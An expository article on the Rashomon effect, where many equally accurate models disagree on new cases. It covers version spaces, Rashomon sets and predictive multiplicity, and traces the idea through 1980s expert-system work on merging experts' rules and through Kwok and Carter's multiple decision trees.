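# The Rashomon effect: models that fit the same cases and disagree elsewhere, from expert rules to deep learning

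## How different models can fit the same cases

The Rashomon effect occurs when many different models fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named it in 2001, though people who build models from examples had run into it earlier. It appears in handwritten expert rules, decision trees and large neural networks. Two models may agree on every case anyone has checked but give opposite answers on the next one, and comparing their scores doesn't help in choosing between them.

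### Cases, trees and rules

Here, a model is anything that takes a description of a case and returns an answer. For example, it might take a patient's symptoms and return "treat" or "do not treat". Its builders develop it using training cases, whose right answers they already know. Since a model could store those answers, the builders test it on other cases that they kept out of training. The share of these it gets right is its held-out accuracy. The held-out cases come from the same source as the training cases, such as the same hospital in the same years.

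A decision tree classifies a case through a branching series of questions about it. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, explained the idea with fourteen Saturday mornings, each described by outlook, temperature, humidity and wind, and marked as suitable or unsuitable for an unnamed activity. One small tree, which starts with the outlook, classifies all fourteen correctly. An overcast morning is suitable, a sunny one is suitable if the humidity is normal, and a rainy one is suitable if there is no wind. Writing out each path of the tree gives a rule set, a collection of if-then statements such as "if sunny and humid, then unsuitable". Experts can also write a rule set directly.

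A model is consistent if it gives the right answer on every training case. Quinlan remarked that where one correct tree exists there are usually many, and a simple count gives an idea of how many. The four attributes allow 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 kinds of morning. The fourteen training mornings are all different, so 22 kinds remain unseen, and a model could put each of those in either class. So 2²², or 4,194,304, different ways of sorting mornings are consistent with the training cases, and a large enough tree can express any of them.

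### Two clinics

In a hypothetical clinic, fever and cough always occur together, and only patients with both need treatment. The rules "treat if fever" and "treat if cough" each score 100% on both the training patients and the held-out patients. More patients from this clinic would not help distinguish the rules, because every one of them would have both symptoms or neither.

In a second clinic, 30 of 100 patients have exactly one of the two symptoms, and the rules disagree only on those 30. If only fever matters, "treat if fever" is still right for every patient, while "treat if cough" is right for 70%. Two other rules fit the first clinic perfectly, and the table lists all four.

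| Rule | Both symptoms | Fever only | Cough only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat if fever | treat | treat | no | no |
| Treat if cough | treat | no | treat | no |
| Treat if fever and cough | treat | no | no | no |
| Treat if fever or cough | treat | treat | treat | no |

Suppose 20 of the 30 patients have only a fever, 10 have only a cough, and fever is still what matters. Then the "and" rule scores 80% in the second clinic and the "or" rule scores 90%, though all four rules scored 100% in the first.

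### Version spaces and the need for bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell used the term "version space" for the set of all hypotheses that agree with every training example. The four rules in the table are the version space for the first clinic, if the learner may consider any rule based on fever and cough. There are sixteen such rules, because each of the four kinds of patient can get either answer. The training data fixes the answers for "both" and "neither", which leaves four rules.

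Two of the four remaining rules prescribe treatment for a patient who has only a fever, and the other two do not. If the learner may consider every possible rule, the consistent rules split evenly like this on every unseen case. Reversing a consistent rule's answer on one unseen kind of case gives another consistent rule, since no training case is affected, so the rules form pairs that disagree on that case. Mitchell argued from this in 1980 that a learner with no preference among consistent hypotheses can do no more than repeat its examples.

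A learner's preference among rules that fit the same cases comes from its inductive bias. Gordon and desJardins, in a 1995 survey, quote Mitchell's definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. They widen this to any factor that influences how a learner defines or selects its hypotheses, and they divide bias into representational and procedural. A representational bias limits what the learner can express, so a program that can only write one-question rules will never return the "and" rule. A procedural bias comes from how the program searches.

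Quinlan's program ID3 has a procedural bias. At each step it picks the question that most reduces the uncertainty about the answer. For the Saturday mornings, asking about outlook gains 0.246 bits of information, humidity 0.151, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029, so ID3 puts outlook at the top of the tree. This method tends to produce small trees, which Quinlan preferred because he thought a simpler tree was more likely to capture real structure in the problem.

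That preference is sensible, but it doesn't settle the choice in the clinic example. It rules out the "and" and "or" rules, which need two questions, but leaves fever and cough tied, with one question each and the same information gain. The choice between them is then arbitrary and may depend on the order of the columns in the data file. Since 2020, researchers have called a training procedure like this underspecified.

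### The Rashomon set

Real data rarely allow a perfect score, so a definition that demands consistency is too strict for most purposes. The Rashomon set relaxes it. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as every model whose loss on the training data comes within a fixed margin of the best:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here F is the class of models being considered, L is the loss (a number that is larger for worse models, such as the share of wrong answers), f* is the model in F with the smallest loss, and ε is the margin. The Rashomon set is the version space when the loss is the error rate, the best model makes no errors, and the margin is zero.

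The size of the set depends heavily on the analyst's choices, including the class F. The first clinic has two perfect models with one-question rules and four with two-question rules. The class grows very fast as more features and questions are allowed. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of possible trees at more than 9 × 10²⁰ for ten yes/no features and at most four questions on any path. Semenova and colleagues therefore also report the Rashomon ratio, which is the share of the class that falls inside the set. For the first clinic, with all sixteen rules allowed and no margin, the ratio is 4/16.

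Changing the loss can change which model is best, and therefore which models belong to the set. Xin and colleagues score a tree by its error rate plus a small penalty for each leaf (end point). In one of their examples, the best tree had only one leaf, so it gave everyone the same answer. When they replaced the error rate with balanced accuracy, which gives the two classes equal weight however rare one of them is, the best tree had six leaves.

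*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains that a margin of 0.01 admits models whose accuracy is within 1% of the best model's. Margins of 1 to 3% are typical, according to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025). Some papers use a relative margin instead, so it is worth checking which kind a count refers to. When Xin and colleagues admitted every tree whose score was within 15% of the optimum on a well-known set of criminal records, they got 10¹² trees. The size of the set also depends on the number of records. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) derives a formula in which the size behaves like B to the power N for a large number N of records. The base B rises with the margin until it reaches 2, at which point every possible pattern of yes and no answers qualifies.

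Definitions also differ in the model and data they use for comparison. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, start from a reference model, such as a flowchart an emergency department already uses, and distinguish the set measured on the available data from the set one would find with unlimited data. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, use held-out cases. They trained models to predict what a car will do next in a traffic scene, using the same training cases each time but a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They kept every model that reached at least 95% of the best one's performance, which included all 100 of their tree-based models and 32 of their 116 neural networks.

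Noise in the data tends to enlarge the set of models that fit about equally well. If identical patients sometimes have different outcomes, no model can do very well and many do about equally badly. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that noise also makes complicated models do worse on new cases, so modellers move to a simpler class, where a larger fraction of the models look equally good. She suggests that the effect may be weaker when the right answer is never in doubt, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. Even without noise, several models can fit equally well if two features always move together. The clinic data has no noise, and four rules still fit it perfectly.

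### Three kinds of difference

Models that fit the same cases equally well can differ only in form. They can also give different answers, either on new cases from the same source or under distribution shift, when the cases a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. Counting the models doesn't show which of these differences they have.

Differences in form are very common among trees. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example of two trees that return "yes" only when both X₁ and X₂ are true. One tests X₁ first and the other tests X₂ first, but they agree on every possible case. The order can still matter in practice, because if X₁ is missing and X₂ is false, the tree that starts with X₁ cannot make a prediction, while the other returns "no".

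On the same criminal records (6,907 people, and whether each was arrested again within two years of leaving prison), the Rashomon set of small trees contained 12,785 trees on average. Removing duplicates of this sort left 2,135. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) then accounted for how answers to questions about the same quantity constrain each other (anyone under 30 is also under 40), which reduced the number to 641. The original count was about twenty times the number of distinct sets of answers the trees could give.

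Even the reduced sets include some models that differ only on cases that cannot occur. In a collection of breast-tumour data, some trees differ only for cell nuclei with a large area and a small perimeter, which are geometrically impossible, so those trees are the same in practice. Someone who knew only the first clinic might wrongly dismiss a fever without a cough as impossible too, but many patients at the second clinic have a fever and no cough.

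Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, set out to measure how models differ on cases from the same source. They use the term predictive multiplicity for models that perform almost equally well but give conflicting answers for the same individuals. Their toy problem has 100 cases and two yes/no features, with 25 cases for each combination, and the right answer is yes when exactly one feature is present. They allow only linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. No linear classifier can get all four groups right. The four best classifiers each get three groups right, for an accuracy of 75%, and each fails on a different group. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, and every case gets conflicting answers from at least one pair.

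Marx and colleagues count conflicts on the training cases. Consistent models cannot, by definition, conflict on those cases, but they can conflict on later cases from the same source if the training cases included no examples of a rare combination. If one patient in 200 at the first clinic had a fever without a cough, for example, a few hundred records could easily include no such patient.

Under distribution shift, the models give different predictions because the cases have changed. The fever rule and the cough rule give the same answer for every patient in the first clinic, but different answers for 30 of every 100 patients in the second.

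### How far two accurate models can disagree

Accuracy does put a ceiling on disagreement. Let two models have error rates e₁ and e₂ on cases from some source. Wherever they give different answers, at most one of them can be right, so at least one is wrong. Every case of disagreement is therefore an error by the one model or by the other, and the share of such cases cannot exceed the two error rates added together:

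share of cases on which they disagree ≤ e₁ + e₂

The less accurate two models are, the more they can disagree. If each is 98% accurate, they can disagree on at most 4% of cases. At 75% accuracy they can disagree on half, as the linear classifiers in the toy problem do, because no two of them fail on the same case. Marx and colleagues prove a similar bound for the Rashomon set. If the best model has error rate e, any model whose error rate is within ε of e disagrees with the best model on at most 2e + ε of the cases.

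The inequality also gives a lower bound on error. If two models disagree on 30% of cases, their error rates add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is wrong at least 15% of the time. Anyone can calculate this bound without knowing the right answers by running both models on the new cases and counting disagreements, but the count does not show which model makes more errors.

The ceiling on disagreement applies only to cases from the source on which the error rates hold, and only to those cases taken as a whole. Two models that are each 99% accurate overall could disagree about every member of a group that makes up 2% of cases. Held-out accuracy is also only an estimate. If a model makes no errors on 300 held-out patients, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

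Error rates measured on one source of cases don't limit how often two models can disagree on cases from another. In the first clinic both rules have an error rate of zero, so they cannot disagree there. They disagree on 30% of patients in the second clinic, and they would disagree on every patient in a third clinic where everyone had exactly one of the two symptoms. To find out which rule is right, someone has to look for patients with only one of the symptoms, and the first clinic has none.

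## Experts who describe the same field differently: map-makers and wine advisers (1989)

Two doctors in the same clinic could write different rules from experience, one "treat if fever" and the other "treat if cough", without looking at a table of cases. Builders of expert systems often faced this situation in the 1970s and 1980s. An expert system is a program that gives specialist advice, usually by applying a set of rules, and its builders got most of the rules by questioning specialists. In *Knowledge Acquisition Tools based on Personal Construct Psychology*, Gaines and Shaw name this reliance on human experts as one of the two things that distinguish the work from ordinary software engineering.

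A programmer can take the rules of a settled science from a textbook. Shaw and Gaines, in *Comparing Conceptual Structures*, point out that people developed expert systems for unsettled fields, where the main source of knowledge was what individual specialists thought. A second specialist could therefore add a good deal, but might also supply rules that contradicted those of the first. Trice and Davis (1989), in *Consensus Knowledge Acquisition*, report that developers usually dealt with such conflicts by working with only one expert, by making one expert a "knowledge czar" with the final word in any dispute, or by telling the experts to reach agreement among themselves. The last method is of little use if the experts don't know that they disagree, and Gaines and Shaw (1989), in *Comparing the Conceptual Systems of Experts*, warn that disagreements over words and concepts are sometimes tacit.

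### Specialists judging specialists

An evaluation of MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford to recommend antibiotics for serious infections, illustrates how much medical specialists can differ. An early assessment of its advice on blood infections was hard to interpret, partly because the assessors were not blinded and partly because they disagreed about the best treatment for the test cases. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) therefore ran a blinded test on meningitis, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*.

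A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, and drugs had to be chosen for each before anyone had identified the organism responsible. Yu and colleagues collected prescriptions from MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, and added the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then wrote their own recommendation for each case and rated the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable, giving 800 ratings in total. The raters did not know who had written which prescription, or that one of the prescribers was a program.

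The evaluators accepted MYCIN's prescriptions in 65% of their ratings. They accepted those of the five faculty specialists in 55.5% on average, with a range from 42.5% to 62.5%, and the student's in 30%. So specialists in the treatment of meningitis rejected other specialists' prescriptions nearly half the time. In one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the eight evaluators prescribed penicillin alone. The other four evaluators wanted chloramphenicol as well and rated penicillin alone as not acceptable.

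Yu and colleagues also checked whether each prescription would have worked against the organism that the laboratory eventually found. MYCIN, three of the faculty and the hospital's own doctors passed this test in all ten cases, but the evaluators' acceptance rates for their prescriptions ranged from 42.5% to 65%.

The test was lenient, which helps explain the tie. A doctor who prescribes several broad-spectrum drugs will rarely miss the organism, and the hospital's doctors gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, although one or none would have been enough in six of those eight. With only ten cases, a prescriber who missed nothing could still miss about a quarter of such cases in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level. The physician had also picked hard cases, so Yu and colleagues expected specialists to agree more often on routine ones.

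### The repertory grid

The evaluators' ratings showed that they disagreed but revealed little about why. Shaw and Gaines looked for differences earlier, in the concepts that experts use before they write any rules. They used the repertory grid, which the clinical psychologist George Kelly described in 1955. Kelly asked people to compare the important figures in their lives, and used the distinctions they drew to learn how they saw the world. Gaines and Shaw proposed in 1980 that grids could help in building expert systems, and John Boose, working independently, reported in 1984 that grids had helped in a wide range of industrial projects.

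A grid is a table of ratings. Each column is an item from the expert's field, each row is an attribute with two opposite ends, and each cell holds a number that places the item between those ends. In a study of geographers who specialised in mapping techniques, the items were ways of making a map from scattered measurements, such as hand contouring, which means drawing the lines by eye, and kriging, which estimates values between the measured points statistically. The geographers supplied the attributes themselves. One geographer's grid had 12 techniques and 18 attributes. One of those attributes ran from 1, "heavy computing load", to 9, "no computing load", and the geographer rated universal kriging 1 and hand contouring 9.

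To compare two experts, Shaw and Gaines first have them agree on a list of items. Working alone, each expert then chooses attributes and rates the items on them. The experts next exchange grids with the ratings removed, and each rates the items on the other's attributes, which makes four grids in total. With n experts, each completes their own grid and n − 1 exchanged grids.

A program then compares the grids in two ways. It checks whether one expert has any attribute, under any name, that sorts the items as the other expert's attribute does. It also checks whether the two experts give similar ratings when they use the same label. Shaw and Gaines distinguish four possible outcomes:

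| | Same distinction | Different distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Same term | Consensus | Conflict |
| Different terms | Correspondence | Contrast |

Two of the geographers, experts A and B, were in consensus on "interval data – nominal data", which separates techniques for numerical measurements from those for named categories. They were in correspondence when A used "low level" and "high level" data to make nearly the same division as B's "nominal" and "interval or ratio" data. Conflict is more likely to cause confusion, because two people who use the same word have no obvious reason to check whether they mean the same thing by it. Shaw and Gaines found no significant contrast between A and B, possibly because the two worked closely together. They illustrate contrast with a theorem that one person may prove by algebra and another by geometry, with only the result in common.

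### What the geographers' grids contained

In the exchange, expert B rated 11 techniques on 12 of expert A's attributes, using a scale from 1 to 5. The program gave each attribute a match score, which is 100 when the two sets of ratings are identical. The published scores fit this formula:

match = 100 × (1 − total difference in ratings / largest possible total difference)

Two ratings on a five-point scale can differ by at most 4, so the largest possible total difference across 11 techniques is 44. On "interval data – nominal data", A and B differed by 3 on one technique and by 1 on another, which gives a score of 100 × (1 − 4/44), or 90.9. Four of the 12 attributes scored above 80, the level that Shaw and Gaines required for consensus. Five scored below 70 and counted as conflicts.

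One of the lowest scores, 47.7, was for "requires no model – requires model". Two people rating at random would average 60 on this scale if they used all five numbers equally often, so A and B agreed no more than chance would predict, even though they shared the label. Among the techniques, they differed most over probability mapping, which A thought required a model and B thought did not. When the researchers asked about this, the explanation depended on what one means by "model". If a programmer had simply pooled rules from A and B that began "if the technique requires a model", the same words would have referred to different techniques depending on who had written the rule.

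Shaw and Gaines also compared grids that A and B had built separately. For each of A's 16 attributes, the program looked for the closest match among B's 18. Ten of the 16 (62.5%) had a match above the 80 level, compared with 33.3% in the exchange. This seems to suggest that the two experts shared many ideas that they described in different words.

The two percentages don't support that conclusion, because they come from different grids. The separately built grids came later, after A and B had discussed the earlier ones, and were larger, with 12 techniques and a nine-point scale. On whether a technique "honours" the data points, A and B scored 50.0 in the exchange and 86.5 in the later comparison. Shaw and Gaines think this probably reflects the order of the work and the study's more complex method.

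High scores were also easier to get in the second comparison. In the exchange, each of A's attributes could be matched only with B's understanding of the same attribute. In the later comparison, the program could choose the best of 18 attributes and swap the two ends of a scale if that improved the match. Some of the resulting pairs are only loosely related in meaning. The best match for A's "new geographical technique – old geographical technique" was B's "not widely used – widely used", at 86.5. New techniques may tend to be little used, but the two ideas are different. B's "local – global" was the best match for four of A's attributes, including "discontinuous – continuous".

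Shaw and Gaines recognise this limitation. A high match means that two attributes sort the listed techniques alike, and an expert can reject the match by naming another technique that the attributes sort differently. For example, a new technique that was already widely used would separate "new" from "not widely used", just as a patient with a fever and no cough separates the two rules in the first clinic.

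The study had a third geographer, expert C. B's grid contained matches above 80 for 71.4% of C's attributes, while C's grid contained matches for only 31.3% of A's. Shaw and Gaines inferred that B knew the subject more deeply than either colleague, and that C had a different point of view or background. The claim about depth is doubtful because B listed 18 attributes, compared with 16 for A and 14 for C, and a longer list offers more chances of a match whether or not its author knows more.

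Shaw and Gaines advise builders not to force a false consensus on a group of experts by assuming there is one correct terminology. Their program compares only the experts' ratings, without treating any expert as correct. The experts can then discuss a difference and either remove it or keep it. If they keep it, the builders can tag each rule with its expert's name.

### Two wine experts and a program

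Andrew Trice and Randall Davis, at MIT, wrote a prototype program called CARTER to help two experts agree on one rule set. The program starts with a rule set from each expert. Trice and Davis also assume that each expert can solve the whole problem, and that the two share some basic assumptions and have equal influence on the result.

Their worked example has two imaginary wine experts, Kevin and Mary, who have each written rules for choosing a wine to go with dinner. CARTER first identifies what each set of rules is for by finding the one attribute that appears in conclusions but never in conditions. For Kevin this is the wine's region, and for Mary it is the wine's name.

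The program has no information about what these labels mean, so it relies on indirect evidence. It compares the labels themselves, the values each attribute can take, and the attributes that lead to or follow from each one. Kevin's "region" and Mary's "name" don't match on any of these. CARTER next compares "region" with the intermediate steps in Mary's rules and finds no match. It then compares "name" with the intermediate steps in Kevin's rules and finds a good match with "wine grape". The labels differ, but the two attributes share eight values, including Chablis, Riesling and Zinfandel, and both depend on the wine's colour, sweetness and body. So Kevin's rules probably go one step further than Mary's, from a grape to a region.

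CARTER offers the experts a choice between adding region to Mary's rules and removing it from Kevin's. They choose to remove it, and agree to call the shared attribute "wine type". Only one of the experts has used some of its values. Kevin recommends Pinot gris when the colour should be white and the taste dry, and Mary recommends Soave, so the program suggests that the two may be the same thing. The experts reject the suggestion because these are different wines. As with the geographers' attributes, two terms can have the same role in a system without having the same meaning.

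Once the experts have agreed on what their words mean, CARTER compares individual rules and finds a contradiction. Kevin's rule is "if the main dish is turkey, the wine is white", and Mary's is "if the main dish is turkey, the wine is rosé". The program considers three explanations. "White" and "rosé" might be synonyms, but the agreed vocabulary rules that out. Each expert might accept the other's rule and have forgotten to include it, but Kevin and Mary say this is not the case. The third explanation is that both rules are too general, because each expert relied on a condition that neither wrote down.

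When the program presents this possibility, the experts mention the sauce. Kevin had been thinking of turkey without sauce, and Mary of turkey in a sweet sauce. They resolve the contradiction by adding the sauce to both rules.

| Turkey dinner | Kevin's original rule | Mary's original rule | The two revised rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sauce | white | rosé | white |
| Sweet sauce | white | rosé | rosé |
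| Any other sauce | white | rosé | no answer yet |

The original rules conflict at every turkey dinner, although each suits the dinners its author had in mind. The revised rules are compatible but cover fewer dinners. Turkey with gravy, for example, now needs another rule. The experts still have to agree on a list of sauces and add them to their other rules about main dishes, which may bring up new discrepancies to resolve.

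Trice and Davis distinguish four ways to resolve a discrepancy. In negation, one expert changes a judgement after the other persuades them it is wrong. In incorporation, one expert adds something the other already has, or the other removes it, as Kevin did with the region. In compromise, both change what they have, for example by replacing two older names with "wine type". In elaboration, both add something missing from both rule sets, as they did with the sauce.

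Trice and Davis were surprised by how many inconsistencies people could resolve without formal argument or a vote, citing the ten entries in CARTER's catalogue of discrepancies. They did not test the program with real experts or measure the quality of a merged rule set. They assume that two experts' combined rules can do better than one expert's, but they say some merged sets may be worse than either original. They also expect CARTER to do badly when the two rule sets have little in common, because it needs some matching terms to start from. Even different abbreviations for the same value can cause trouble.

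### Rules as justifications

Paul Compton and R. Jansen offered a general explanation for omissions like the sauce in a paper first presented in 1989. As UNSW's *Ripple Down Rules* summarises the argument, experts can never explain how they reach a conclusion. Instead, they justify it as correct in a particular context. Someone who recommends white wine with turkey will mention whatever seems enough to defend the choice to the person asking, and has no reason to bring up sauce if none is being served.

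If this is right, even a patient interviewer can't get a finished rule set by interviewing an expert. Compton and Jansen concluded that builders must collect knowledge gradually and from actual cases. Compton and others developed this into a method called ripple-down rules. When the system gives a wrong answer, an expert adds a rule for that case. The new rule must use a feature that distinguishes the case from the stored case that prompted the faulty rule, so that the answer for the stored case stays the same.

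Suppose Kevin's system begins with the rule "turkey, therefore white" and a plain turkey dinner as its stored case. A customer then orders turkey in a sweet sauce, and Kevin thinks white wine is wrong. He must say how this dinner differs from the stored one. The obvious difference is the sauce, which becomes an exception to the rule. To get the same information, CARTER asks two experts to think of a factor they may have left out, which works only if they can imagine the right dinner.

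One pathology laboratory has used the method successfully on a large scale to add comments to patients' test reports. Its pathologists built more than 16,000 rules and processed over six million reports. This is good evidence that experts can write rules as an extension of their ordinary work, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim that they can never explain how they reach a conclusion. The method also doesn't settle disputes between experts who want different answers for the same case, such as the four evaluators who accepted penicillin alone and the four who did not.

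Rules that depend on unstated context are most likely to fail on unfamiliar cases. Compton, Preston and colleagues, in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, report that experts' answers become rather speculative when the data fall outside their experience, and that even after testing a system in advance, its builders don't know which errors remain or when they will occur. To warn of possible errors, their system records, for each path through the rules, the values of every attribute in the cases that have followed it, including attributes that don't appear in the rules. An expert then checks any new case with a value not seen before on that path.

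This would work well for a system that used only the fever rule and had seen only the first clinic's patients. The system would warn about a patient with a fever but no cough, because every earlier patient on the "treat" path had a cough. It would also warn about a patient with only a cough, because nobody on the "do not treat" path had one. Every patient on whom the fever and cough rules disagree would therefore reach a doctor, even though the system did not contain the cough rule.

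In an earlier trial, the group rebuilt 600 rules of a medical expert system by hand. The warnings caught every error the system made, but about 40% of cases produced an unnecessary warning. Later tests on larger collections of cases used simulated experts, programs that chose the conditions of each new rule in place of a person. Compton and colleagues found that the warnings in these tests identified many errors but missed others. The check covers one attribute at a time, so it can miss a new combination of values that have each occurred separately.

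### Merging the rules or keeping the dissent

Trice and Davis argue for merging because they think different answers come from different knowledge. A vote between Kevin and Mary would choose a colour without anyone finding out about the sauce. Averaging numerical answers has a similar weakness, and it makes sense only if the experts' errors are random. Experts who have had no chance to discuss the reasoning may also be unwilling to take responsibility for a result that someone else has calculated from their answers.

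Other builders preferred to keep the disagreement. John Boose and Jeffrey Bradshaw's 1987 system Aquinas could store conflicting expertise and, according to Shaw and Gaines, let users ask for dissenting opinions. Users can then see that a recommendation is disputed. They can't see this in a merged rule set, which may also include rules that one expert still doubts but accepted out of politeness or fatigue.

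Trice and Davis criticise Boose's earlier work for putting both experts' rules into one system, labelled by author, and leaving the user to decide whom to believe or how much weight to give each. They add that it offered only modest help in reaching agreement. Boose had each expert fill in a new grid using everyone's terms, and accepted that they might have to guess what unfamiliar terms meant. The criticism is fair in the turkey example, because a diner who hears that Kevin recommends white and Mary recommends rosé learns nothing about the sauce and may choose the wrong expert for the meal.

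It is much less convincing for the meningitis case. All eight evaluators had the same clinical summary, but they split evenly over whether to add a second drug before anyone had identified the organism. A long discussion might have uncovered an unstated condition. They may also have differed in how they weighed the risk of missing an organism against the harm from unnecessary drugs, and adding information to the summary would not remove that difference. The treating doctor is better off knowing that specialists are divided.

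The two camps were closer in practice than this suggests. Shaw and Gaines wanted experts to discuss their differences before deciding which to keep, and Trice and Davis thought voting or averaging could be useful when discussion had failed. The order of these steps matters more than the choice of camp. Asking for the missing condition first takes little effort, and any disagreement that remains is more likely to be real and worth showing to the user.

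### How close this comes to the Rashomon effect

Shaw and Gaines found that experts in the same field described it differently, and so did Trice and Davis. In hindsight, both findings look like early examples of the Rashomon effect, although neither pair of researchers presented the problem as one of equally accurate models or measured whether their experts did equally well on the same cases.

The geographers rated a common list of techniques, but there were no right answers to score them against. Whether a technique "requires a model" depends on what "model" means, and a low match between two people's ratings doesn't show which of them makes better maps. Shaw and Gaines's full procedure also produces rules from the grids, and the experts rate a sample of these rules from correct to incorrect. The paper gives no such ratings for the geographers, and an expert's approval of a rule would be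 weaker evidence than the rule's record on actual maps.

Trice and Davis assumed that Kevin and Mary were both competent. No one tested the two rule sets on the same dinners and counted the good recommendations. If someone had, the turkey rules would probably not have tied. Kevin's would have been right every time on plain turkey and wrong every time on turkey in a sweet sauce, and Mary's the reverse. Kevin and Mary disagreed because they had different cases in mind, whereas the fever and cough rules tied on the same patients.

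The MYCIN evaluation comes closer to measuring the effect. All the prescribers worked on the same ten cases, and five of them got perfect scores on a test with a known answer, though the evaluators judged their prescriptions very differently. But the evaluation compared ten sets of prescriptions, and only the rules behind MYCIN's had been written down. A proper measurement would need explicit models and cases with recorded outcomes, which people who induce rules from data start with.

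## Eight decision trees for next-day rain (1988)

Interviewing experts was slow even when they agreed. Quinlan estimated that it typically produced a few rules per person per day, while a complex system could need hundreds or thousands. Some builders therefore asked experts only for example cases with their answers, and had a program induce the rules from them. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, compared this to training an apprentice, which an expert does mostly through well-chosen examples.

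### An expert's rules and induced rules

The best-known comparison of the two methods dealt with soybean diseases in Illinois. Plant pathologists described how they recognised each disease, and researchers wrote these descriptions as rules. Separately, a program produced its own rules from a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. The researchers then tested both sets of rules on the same 340 cases, allowing more than one diagnosis for each case. Michalski and Chilausky first published this work in 1980, and they report in *Knowledge Acquisition by Encoding Expert Rules versus Computer Induction from Examples* (1999) that the program's rules did better. The scores appear in a 1983 article by Michalski, Davis and colleagues, *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*.

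| | Expert's rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis among those offered | 96.9% | 100% |
| Average number of diagnoses offered | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The expert's rules nearly always included the right disease but often ranked another one first. The induced rules ranked the right disease first in 88 more cases, so this is not an example of the Rashomon effect, which requires models that perform about equally well. An earlier trial had a similar result. According to Michie, the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen's rules were right for 83% of 376 new cases, and for 93% after he worked to improve them. The induced rules got one case wrong, and Jacobsen adopted them for reference.

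Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, object that Michalski and Chilausky's program already contained some expert knowledge, so the comparison was not purely between rules obtained by asking experts and rules induced from cases. In their small test, 14 business students each graded about 95 imaginary lecturers and then wrote down the rules they thought they had followed. For every student, a neural network trained on 70% of their grades predicted the rest better than the student's own rules did. The students were not experts and had only one attempt at writing their rules, but the result fits Compton and Jansen's view that people justify their conclusions without being able to explain how they reached them.

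The expert's soybean rules and the induced ones also contradicted each other in places. The expert's rule for phyllosticta leaf spot required normal or high rainfall, while the induced rule required normal or low rainfall. Marion Edwards pointed this out in a note that Bloedorn (1992) passed on in *Soybean data explanation*. In the public version of the data, all ten cases of the disease that Edwards examined had normal or low rainfall. In a version from Michalski's group, all 17 had normal or high rainfall. Edwards could not determine which version was correct, or reproduce the published scores from the public data.

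### How ID3 grows one tree

ID3 builds a tree from the top, starting with all the training cases in one group. If a group contains p cases with the answer yes and n with the answer no, its uncertainty in bits is

I(p, n) = − p/(p+n) × log₂(p/(p+n)) − n/(p+n) × log₂(n/(p+n))

This is 1 when the group is evenly split and 0 when every case has the same answer. A question A divides the group into smaller groups, with pᵢ and nᵢ cases in each. The information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty:

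gain(A) = I(p, n) − Σ (pᵢ+nᵢ)/(p+n) × I(pᵢ, nᵢ)

Nine of Quinlan's fourteen Saturday mornings are suitable and five are not, which gives an uncertainty of 0.940. Splitting the mornings by outlook gives three groups: five sunny mornings, two of them suitable; four overcast mornings, all suitable; and five rainy mornings, three of them suitable. The sunny and rainy groups each have an uncertainty of 0.971, and the overcast group has none.

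gain(outlook) = 0.940 − (5/14 × 0.971 + 4/14 × 0 + 5/14 × 0.971) = 0.246

After splitting the cases by outlook, ID3 repeats the calculation within each group until all the cases in a group have the same outcome. It never revises an earlier choice, so it can miss a better tree. Information gain also favours questions with many possible answers. *Decision Tree Induction Systems* (Buntine, 1987) explains that extra branches make it easier for a tree to match the data by chance.

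Making ID3 start with humidity, which has the second-highest gain, and letting it choose the rest produces a tree that looks different from the original but gives the same answer for all 36 kinds of morning. Starting with temperature, which has the lowest gain, changes some answers. For example, the original tree classes a hot, sunny morning with normal humidity as suitable, while the temperature-first tree classes it as unsuitable. Both trees classify all fourteen training mornings correctly, because none of those mornings was hot and sunny with normal humidity.

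People who used these programs knew that other trees were possible. Bloomfield, in *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, warned that the tree built by a commercial package derived from ID3 was not the only one possible for a set of cases, and that adding one case could produce a very different tree. Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction*, defended the method by citing the soybean scores but did not respond to this point.

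### Eight trees for rain and seven for students

In *Multiple Decision Trees*, Suk Wah Kwok and Chris Carter (1988) of the University of Sydney describe how they deliberately built several trees from the same cases. They used a modified ID3 that listed the possible questions in order of information gain and let the user choose one near the head of the list. They overrode the program only near the top of the tree, because a choice there affects every question below it.

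Kwok and Carter used two data sets. The first had 35 facts about each day's weather, such as humidity, wind direction and cloud, and the task was to predict whether it would rain the next day. They trained on 3,000 days and tested on 2,516. The second described first-year computer science students by their school marks, faculty and questionnaire answers, and the task was to predict who would pass. It had 250 training cases and 196 test cases. They chose these two from ten candidates because ID3 did only moderately well on them and several questions had a high gain at the root, the first question in the tree. The results therefore don't show how common such alternative trees are.

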